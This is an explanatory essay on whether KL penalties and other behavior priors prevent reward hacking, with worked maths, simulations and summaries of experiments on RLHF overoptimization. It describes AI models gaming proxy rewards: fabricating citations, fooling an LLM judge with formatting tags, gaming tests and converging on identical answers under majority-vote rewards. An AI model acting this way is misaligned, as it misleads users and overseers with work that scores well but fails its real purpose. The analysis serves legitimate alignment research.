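# Do behavior priors prevent reward hacking, or only make it look normal?

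## Background: imperfect rewards and training that stays close to trusted behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it that they can measure. A program that becomes very good at earning this reward may stop doing what the designers wanted. A common safeguard is to also reward the program for keeping its behavior close to that of a trusted model or recording. Researchers disagree about what this safeguard guarantees.

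*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows the problem in a simulation of a highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving. A neural network set the acceleration of the others, given their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger ones learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. The highway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose. But the average commute got longer, because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

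Suppose nineteen cars drive along the highway at 100 km/h and one waits on the ramp. The average speed is 95 km/h. If the waiting car merges and everybody slows to 90, the average falls to 90. The average is therefore higher if the car stays on the ramp for the whole simulation.

A *policy* is the rule the program follows, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The *true reward* is what the designers want, here short commutes, and it cannot be fully observed during training. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect stand-in that training maximizes, here average speed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true reward plus an error term, so the *reward error* is the proxy minus the true reward. The error is tolerable in ordinary traffic, where fast roads usually mean short commutes, but it is enormous when a car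 is parked on the ramp. Parking there is an *exploit*, a behavior that earns high proxy reward and low true reward.

Pan and colleagues sort the reward errors they study by origin. The on-ramp error comes from measuring the wrong quantity, speed instead of commute time. A designer can also measure the right quantities but weight them badly, for example by penalizing hard acceleration too little when emissions matter too. Measurements can also be too narrow in scope. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Language models have another source of error because their reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Kwa and colleagues attribute reward-model errors to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes.

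*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls, which requires a baseline for the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a trusted policy as that baseline. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy does. In the highway example, the trusted policy is the model of human driving, and the policy that parks cars clearly earns less true reward than it does. A mediocre trained policy that still beat ordinary drivers on commute time would not count as hacking. The definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the trusted policy's behavior. This rules out cases where, for example, the designers mistakenly rewarded long commutes, since the result would be terrible but nobody would call it a hack.

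### Two ways to hold a policy near trusted behavior

Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so an obvious remedy is to let the program pursue average speed but penalize it for driving in ways that people do not. Training then holds the new policy close to a trusted policy, or to a model of trusted behavior, called the *reference policy*. The name *behavior prior* comes from *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020), where the aim was mainly faster learning, because a program that already has some idea of how sensible bodies move has less to search through. The name fits any training term that rewards resemblance to trusted behavior, whatever its purpose. Two such terms matter most for reward hacking.

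One way to keep training close to trusted behavior is the KL penalty used for language models. Developers start from a model that already writes decent answers, train a reward model on human judgments, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores, subtracting a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities drift from those of a frozen reference model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same kind of training.

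In practice the computation is short. The model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the penalty at each token as approximately

$$\beta\left(\log \pi(\text{token}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the new model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the text so far. If the new model gives a token probability 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.1, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of 2, or about $0.69\,\beta$. The reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty accrues token by token. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. In the terms of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), it determines how much reward justifies a departure of a given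 size. Some developers adjust it during training to hold the total drift near a target.

Training penalizes the policy for moving away from trusted behavior because a reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says this penalty keeps the policy near such text, and warns that without it training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

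The other behavior prior comes from computer animation. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated humanoids, a dog and a T-Rex on tasks such as walking to a target or dribbling a ball. A *task reward* measures success at the goal and is the proxy here. Characters trained on the task reward alone tend to move unnaturally, so *AMP* adds a *style reward* learned from recordings of real or hand-animated motion. A second network, the *discriminator*, is trained to distinguish the character's movements from the recorded ones, and the character earns more style reward when the discriminator does this less well. In the task experiments, the two rewards have equal weight.

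A penalty for distance and a bonus for resemblance do the same job, so one formula covers both methods:

$$\text{maximize over } \pi: \quad J(\pi, \tilde{R}) \;-\; \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy reward, $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ is the average proxy reward that policy $\pi$ earns, $D$ is some measure of distance from the reference, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that distance. When $\lambda$ is zero, training optimizes only the proxy. When $\lambda$ is very large, training produces a copy of the reference, which is as safe as the reference but makes the training pointless. The formula fits style rewards slightly less well, because their reference is a collection of clips rather than a policy that can be run.

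### What "distance" means

The measure in the KL penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two distributions over the same outcomes $x$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with outcomes weighted by how often the *new* policy produces them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

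The main rival is the *chi-squared divergence*, which uses the ratio itself where KL uses its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose a car at the end of the ramp can either merge or stop. The reference driver stops 1 time in 100, and the new policy stops 10 times in 100. Stopping contributes 0.1 × log 10, about 0.230, to the KL divergence. Merging has become slightly less likely and contributes about −0.086, so the total is 0.144 nats. The chi-squared divergence between the same two policies is 0.82, more than five times as large.

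Now suppose the reference driver stops only 1 time in 10,000, a hundredth as often as before, while the new policy still stops 10 times in 100. The KL divergence rises to 0.60 nats, about four times its earlier value, and the chi-squared divergence rises to 99.8, more than a hundred times its earlier value. So a KL penalty is fairly mild toward behavior that the reference almost never shows, while a chi-squared penalty is severe. If the reference never stops, both divergences are infinite, and no finite proxy reward can offset the penalty for even one stop.

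Either formula needs distributions to compare, and there are two natural candidates. One can go through the situations that the new policy meets and ask, in each, how its action probabilities differ from the reference's. This is closeness of actions, and it is what the KL penalty for language models computes. Or one can compare where the two policies end up. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time:

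$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t).$$

The sum runs over all steps $t$, and $P_\pi$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later visits less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the distribution sum to one.

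Two policies can take similar actions and still differ greatly in occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient whose insulin doses a policy sets every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The proxy reward counts the cost of insulin, so the trained policy tends to give slightly less than the reference policy would. Each dose looks nearly normal, but the effects accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range, in states the reference policy rarely reaches. Style rewards are closer to a comparison of occupancy than of actions, because the discriminator evaluates short transitions between poses, which are movements the character has actually made.

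Occupancy also matters because a policy's average reward, true or proxy, is the reward of each state and action averaged over its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same average true reward, even if nobody can say what the true reward is. This guarantee has no practical use, because a policy with the same occupancy as the trusted policy does not improve on that policy. The dispute is about how much of the guarantee holds when the two occupancies differ.

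### What the distance term leaves out

The distance $D$ depends on the policy and the reference, not on the true reward. Training therefore treats an excellent action and a disastrous one the same if they are equally rare under the reference and score equally on the proxy.

We can state this exactly for the simplest version of the problem, a single decision with a KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by the exponential of the proxy reward divided by $\lambda$, then rescales them to sum to one. Tirumala and colleagues derive a formula of the same shape for longer tasks. In the earlier example, the driver stops 1 time in 100. If stopping scores 3 points higher on the proxy than merging, the new policy stops about 3 percent of the time with $\lambda = 3$, about 17 percent with $\lambda = 1$, and about 80 percent with $\lambda = 0.5$. These figures would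 be the same if stopping were a very good choice that human drivers had mostly overlooked. A behavior prior can therefore protect the true reward only to the extent that unusual behavior and harmful behavior tend to coincide, which depends on the task and the reference.

Opinions differ on whether staying close to trusted behavior prevents reward hacking. The usual rationale for the KL penalty is that it does, because the proxy reward is trustworthy near the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that regularization to the reference can prevent hacking if training measures closeness in the right way, which for them means chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty gives no such protection when the reward error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A third view, mainly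 about style rewards, is that staying close can leave a hack in place and make it look natural. This is an inference from how the method of Peng and colleagues works, not a conclusion they draw themselves. Their discriminator receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet, but no features of the task, so it cannot directly detect that a graceful movement serves the wrong goal.

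These views differ on three questions. The first is whether training measures closeness by actions or by the states reached, and whether that measure uses a logarithm. The second is whether the reference already contains the exploit. If human drivers occasionally parked on the ramp, resembling them would be a much weaker safeguard. The third is whether anyone can detect an exploit that looks normal. The cars on the ramp were easy to catch because no person drives like that, and a behavior prior works by removing such oddities.

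## The case that staying close to a reference policy prevents hacking

A proxy reward is usually most accurate on the behavior its designers looked at while building it. Developers typically fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers from the model they are about to train, so nobody has checked its scores for answers that the starting model would almost never write.

The case for staying close to the reference policy is that training should look for improvements only among behaviors where the proxy is reliable. A designer who trains this way doesn't need a proxy that is right everywhere or a list of exploits to guard against.

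### The best policy under a KL penalty

We can make the argument exact for a single decision, such as choosing a complete answer to a prompt. Let $x$ range over the possible answers. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tilde{R}(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on distance, written $\lambda$ in the general formula. In symbols, the best policy from the highway example is

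$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}.$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) = \log \pi^*(x) - \tilde{R}(x)/\beta + \log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the proxy rewards cancel and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

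The number $Z$ depends on the reference and the proxy but not on $\pi$, so training can only affect the second term. The penalty in that term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Statisticians call $\pi^*$ an *exponential tilt* of the reference. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) note in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, aims at the same policy.

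If the highest and lowest proxy rewards differ by $M$, the tilt can raise a behavior's probability by at most a factor of $e^{M/\beta}$, even if the designers don't know about the behavior. With $M = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ the factor is 7.4, so an exploit that the reference performs once in 10,000 times will occur at most about once in 1,350.

There is also a reason to expect that a mild tilt will help. Write $t$ for $1/\beta$, so that $t = 0$ gives the reference and larger values mean a weaker penalty. Differentiating the average true reward $R$ under the tilted policy $\pi_t$ gives

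$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(R, \tilde{R}).$$

At $t = 0$ the right-hand side is the covariance of true and proxy reward under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking requires the two rewards to correlate under the reference. So whenever their definition applies to a decision of this kind, there is a penalty strong enough that the best policy under it beats the reference on true reward. The proof needs the average of $e^{\tilde{R}/\beta}$ under the reference to be finite, which heavy-tailed reward error can prevent.

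This is the best argument for the KL penalty as a defense against hacking. It shows that a safe $\beta$ exists but gives no way to find one, because the covariance involves the true reward.

### The tilt as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a distribution over texts before anyone has expressed a preference. The factor $e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and it raises the probability of high-scoring texts. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, $\pi^*$.

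Their appendix gives an example in which the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies each text's reference probability by its probability of being inoffensive. The result is the reference model conditioned on writing something inoffensive.

This explains why penalized models keep writing fluent and varied text. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and his coauthors treat this collapse and a badly specified reward as separate problems. Their argument is therefore a good reason to use a KL penalty but only an indirect reason to expect less hacking. Bayes' rule carries any error in the evidence into the posterior, and choosing a small $\beta$ amounts to treating the evidence as very strong. Korbak and his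 coauthors also concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) applies the same reading to tasks with pass/fail rewards, such as math problems with known answers. The weight of every passing answer is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and the weight of every failing answer stays the same. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on passing. Suppose a reference model solves a programming problem honestly 9 percent of the time and games the tests 1 percent of the time. Conditioning on passing raises both rates tenfold, to 90 percent and 10 percent. The model games the tests more often, but the ratio of honest to gamed solutions is still nine to one. That is real protection, because an unpenalized policy could maximize its reward with gamed solutions alone.

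### An example with three behaviors

When the exploit scores higher than honest work, the ratio does change. Suppose a language model can respond to a medical question with a brief answer, a thorough answer, or a fabricated answer full of invented citations. The reference policy produces these with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

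With $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, giving weights of 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074 that sum to $Z = 1.219$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the new probabilities. The KL divergence is the average proxy reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z$, so here it is 0.322 − 0.198 = 0.124 nats. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same calculation gives 1.665 − 0.747 = 0.917, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it gives 7.246 − 3.573 = 3.673.

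| | Brief | Thorough | Fabricated | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 1.81 | −0.70 | 3.67 |

The true reward rises at first because thorough answers start out nine times as common as fabricated ones, so they take most of the probability that brief answers lose. But fabricated answers score one point more than thorough ones, so the tilt multiplies their relative frequency by $e^{1/\beta}$, and they overtake thorough answers at $\beta \approx 0.46$. The average true reward peaks at 0.144 when $\beta \approx 0.82$, where true and proxy reward stop correlating under the tilted policy. Below $\beta \approx 0.53$ the policy does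 worse than the reference, which is reward hacking. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives similar formulas for any problem with finitely many answers and attributes the fall in true reward to the mismatch between the estimated and the true reward.

The developers can see the average proxy reward and the KL divergence, but they can't detect the hacking from either. Both would be the same if the citations were genuine and those answers had a true reward of 2, in which case the best $\beta$ would be as small as possible. Someone has to measure the true reward to tell the two cases apart.

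Measuring it on the reference model's own answers may not help much either. If the developers carefully grade a hundred of them, there is a 37 percent chance that none is fabricated, in which case the reward model will look flawless. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a model with the same structure, in which a judge overrates outputs that the base model rarely produces. They show that if the labeled outputs come from the base model, repairing the judge takes more expert labels as the bad outputs get rarer. They propose labeling outputs that the *optimized* model might produce instead. In their experiments on drafting clinical notes and on sycophancy, repairing the judge on base-model outputs left the hacking in place, while repairing it on outputs chosen their way reduced the hacking. So a proxy can look reliable on the reference's behavior while being wrong about a small part of it, and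 a weakly penalized policy will learn to exploit that part.

### What happened in real language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward rose and then fell in models of the GPT-3 generation. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still argue about the result.

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. They optimized with either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting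 model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. The curves have a simple shape when plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ the later decline. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

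Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the decline was gentler. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers drifting away from those they had trained the proxy on. For a given method and proxy, distance from the starting model predicted quite well when the proxy would start to fail, which supports the premise of the case for staying close.

However, KL distance was a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement. The researchers point out that some large changes to a policy affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior.

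Most of these experiments had no KL penalty. In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same whatever the penalty, but penalized runs settled earlier, at a smaller divergence. They also earned a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping.

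They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

If the penalty only works like early stopping, developers could get the same benefit by training without it, monitoring the KL divergence, and stopping at a chosen value. They also wouldn't have to run a reference model inside the training loop.

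The equivalence is exact in an idealized case. Suppose each step of unpenalized training multiplies the probability of every behavior by $e^{0.1\tilde{R}}$ and rescales. After ten steps the total factor is $e^{\tilde{R}}$, which gives the policy for $\beta = 1$. Training reaches the policy for $\beta = 0.5$ after twenty steps and the policy for $\beta = 0.25$ after forty. It passes through every row of the medical example in order, so stopping at the right step is the same as choosing the right $\beta$. Real networks don't update this neatly, because a change that raises one answer's probability also affects answers to other prompts. Experiments are needed to test whether the equivalence holds in practice.

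*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports Gao and colleagues. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge, a language model that grades answers, and used a much larger judge to check the results. They trained with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies hacked the smaller judge in similar ways at every weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes the opposite position, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence.

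The most useful evidence against the equivalence of penalties and early stopping comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one experiment, they trained models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The penalized models won more comparisons against a set of reference answers than the unpenalized ones at every size: 16.9 against 12.8 percent for the smallest model, 27.6 against 21.7 for the middle one, and 52.8 against 44.2 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers searched for the best penalty strength, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well, and they did not compare the runs at equal KL divergence. Still, the penalty should have added little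 if early stopping had the same effect.

### Resetting the reference

Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, in which training penalizes distance from the reference as usual but replaces the reference with the current policy every 200 steps.

In theory this should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{\tilde{R}/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds the total factor is $e^{k\tilde{R}/\beta}$, the same as from one run with a penalty of $\beta/k$ on the original reference. So five rounds with $\beta = 0.3$ should give the same policy as a single run with $\beta = 0.06$.

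The researchers checked this on a task of summarizing Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true reward, following Gao and colleagues. At step 1,200, where they expected the two runs to match, the proxy rewards were fairly similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed penalty matched the resets, and gradually weakening the penalty during training closed only part of the gap.

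A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.2 percent of the time with a fixed penalty and 78.1 percent with resets. The smaller of two Qwen models raised its win rate from 54.1 to 70.2 percent. The larger Qwen model did not benefit, and its win rate went from 82.5 to 82.0 percent.

So two policies with similar proxy rewards, which the theory of the tilt treats as the same policy, can differ a lot in true reward. The explanation must lie in how training reaches them. Ackermann and colleagues think it involves *sharp* peaks in the proxy reward, where slightly different answers get very different scores. If people would judge two such answers about equally good, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. Such errors are easy to exploit, because a small change in wording earns a lot of reward.

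They turn this into a bound. Take pairs of answers drawn from the policy, and let $P$ be the probability that the two lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other while their proxy scores differ by more than $K$. Assume that the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that $K > L\delta$. Then the reward model's error in predicting human preferences exceeds that of a perfect model by at least

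$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. A policy that sits on sharp peaks has a large $P$, so the reward model must be inaccurate on its answers.

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training makes to the network, tends to be large near sharp peaks. Early in each round of the summarizing experiment, the gradient jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. After the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank. Random changes to the network's parameters then reduced the proxy reward less, a sign of a flatter peak, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. On this account, a reset works because the next round starts from a policy whose answers the reward model scores more accurately.

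If flatness is what matters, training can aim for it directly. *Gradient regularization* does this without a reference policy or KL penalty, by penalizing the size of the gradient. At each step it computes the gradient at the current parameters and again after a small move along that gradient, then uses the difference to steer toward flatter regions.

| Percent | Following instructions (3B) | Math, graded by a judge (1.5B) | Math, graded by rule (0.5B) |
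|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.3 | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| No regularization | 44.2 | 1.9 | 52.1 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 55.5 | 44.2 |
| Reference resets | 49.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2 | 67.8 | 56.2 |

The middle column shows a clear case of hacking. The unregularized model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. A smaller model in the same experiment produced many brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, but gradient regularization did better. In the first column, resets did worse than an ordinary penalty, which weakens the case for resets.

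The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also covers only errors at sharp peaks, but a reward model can be wrong over a broad region, for example by overrating every long answer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then make hacking worse, although they did not observe this. None of their models had more than 3 billion parameters.

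Still, these results suggest that closeness to the reference was only a stand-in for the reliability of the proxy. The proxy works in a region that overlaps with the one near the reference but isn't identical to it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a method that estimates which answers the reward model can score reliably, given its training data, and discourages the rest. Policies trained this way moved further from the reference than KL-penalized ones without overoptimizing, while the KL-penalized policies overoptimized at shorter distances.

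A KL penalty can even favor one exploit over another. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines training without an answer key, in which a model answers a question several times and each answer earns reward for agreeing with the majority. The exploit is to give the same final answer every time, right or wrong. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so it is much smaller for changing the few tokens of the final answer than for changing the whole chain of reasoning. Suppose the reference gives a particular wrong answer 1 time in 100. Giving it every time adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, which is less than 0.01 nats per token in a response of 500 tokens. The penalty therefore pushes training toward a model whose reasoning looks much as it did before but whose final answer is always the same.

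### How much current training still uses a KL penalty

Whether developers use the penalty now depends mainly on where the reward comes from. It remains standard in training on human preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, describes it as typical there.

Reasoning models often learn from tasks whose answers a program can check, and many developers no longer keep the model close to a reference policy during this training. *DAPO* (2025), an early and explicit case, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The same recipe replaces the reward model, a type of proxy prone to hacking, with a rule that gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The developers therefore gave up the protection against a bad proxy after choosing a proxy they considered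 hard to hack.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert observes that regularization practices differ between checkable rewards and human preferences. Lambert's course slides list Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and *DAPO* as recipes without the penalty. They also quote the 2026 report on GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped it, while Kimi K2 kept it.

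Another motive for dropping the KL penalty, besides speed, is that it limits what the model can learn. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for success, the tilt can make a correct line of reasoning at most 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference, so reasoning that the reference hardly ever produces stays rare after training. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff in which the penalty keeps training stable but makes it neglect rare lines of reasoning that would have earned the reward. The last column of the table above fits this account. When a rule graded the math answers, the KL penalty lowered the small model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent, although it made almost no difference to a model three times the size.

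Some developers have kept the penalty to stop training from breaking down. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to fix the problem. A penalty that small can hardly be keeping the policy near trusted behavior, because in the formula for the best policy, a one-point difference in reward would change the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{10{,}000}$. It must be helping by making the updates steadier. The paper also reports that the model earned reward for answers with no reasoning in them and, when a reward for length was added, padded some answers with extra formatting tags.

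Other methods update the reference during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to reason more briefly, which can make them stop reasoning altogether if the policy changes too fast. It penalizes distance from a reference that it regularly resets to the current policy, which prevents sudden jumps but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move. *GuirlVG* (2025) keeps the original reference while training models to locate elements on a screen, a task that matters to computer-using agents. Its results were highly sensitive to $\beta$, and the best ones came from strengthening the penalty whenever the reward was high.

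So a recipe may include a KL penalty for reasons other than preventing hacking, and a recipe without one relies on its answer checker instead. An accurate checker doesn't remove every problem. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition math with a rule that graded final answers. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3 percent by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving slightly. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because the model still did better than its starting point on every group of questions.

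## The case that a KL penalty fails when reward error is heavy-tailed

If the proxy reward occasionally takes enormous values, the average of $e^{\tilde{R}/\beta}$ under the reference can be infinite for every $\beta$, and the proof that a strong enough KL penalty improves on the reference no longer works. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn as much proxy reward as you like, stay as close to the reference in KL divergence as you like, and do no better than the reference on true reward. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

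### Heavy and light tails

Let $\bar{F}(x)$ be the probability that some random quantity exceeds $x$. The quantity is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\,\bar{F}(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

which means that $\bar{F}(x)$ eventually stays above $e^{-ax}$, however small $a$ is. A *light-tailed* quantity has a tail that falls at least as fast as some exponential. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The lognormal distribution and power laws, such as $\bar{F}(x) = x^{-3}$, are heavy-tailed.

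The difference between heavy and light tails grows rapidly at extreme values. A quantity with the heavy tail $x^{-3}$ exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws, and one with the light tail $e^{-x}$ does so once in about 22,000. The first exceeds 100 once in a million draws, and the second once in about $10^{43}$.

Adult height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed. If the heights of two random people add up to four meters, both are probably about two meters tall. If their fortunes add up to two billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other probably isn't rich.

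### Why a rare, huge reward costs so little KL

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, which we can set to zero by subtracting a constant. To build a new reward distribution from this one, Kwa and colleagues choose a number $c$ and a much larger threshold $t$. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that the reward exceeds $t$ under the reference policy. They multiply the probability of every reward above $t$ by the same factor, so that their total probability is $c/t$ instead of $q$, and shrink all the other probabilities slightly so that the total is still one.

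The new mean is at least about $c$. Rewards above $t$ occur with probability $c/t$, so they contribute more than $c$ to the mean. The other rewards still average almost zero when $t$ is large, because their relative probabilities haven't changed.

The probability ratio is constant on each side of the threshold, so the KL divergence has only two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q} + \left(1 - \frac{c}{t}\right)\log\frac{1 - c/t}{1 - q}.$$

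As $t$ grows, the right-hand term goes to zero because $1 - c/t$ and $1 - q$ both approach one. The left-hand term is less than $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{q}$, since $c/t$ is below one. Because the tail is heavy, $q$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for any $a > 0$, so $\log\frac{1}{q}$ is less than $at$ and the left-hand term is less than $ac$. We can choose $a$ as small as we like, so the KL divergence goes to zero while the mean stays at about $c$ or more. Since $c$ can be any number, even a very tight limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the average proxy reward.

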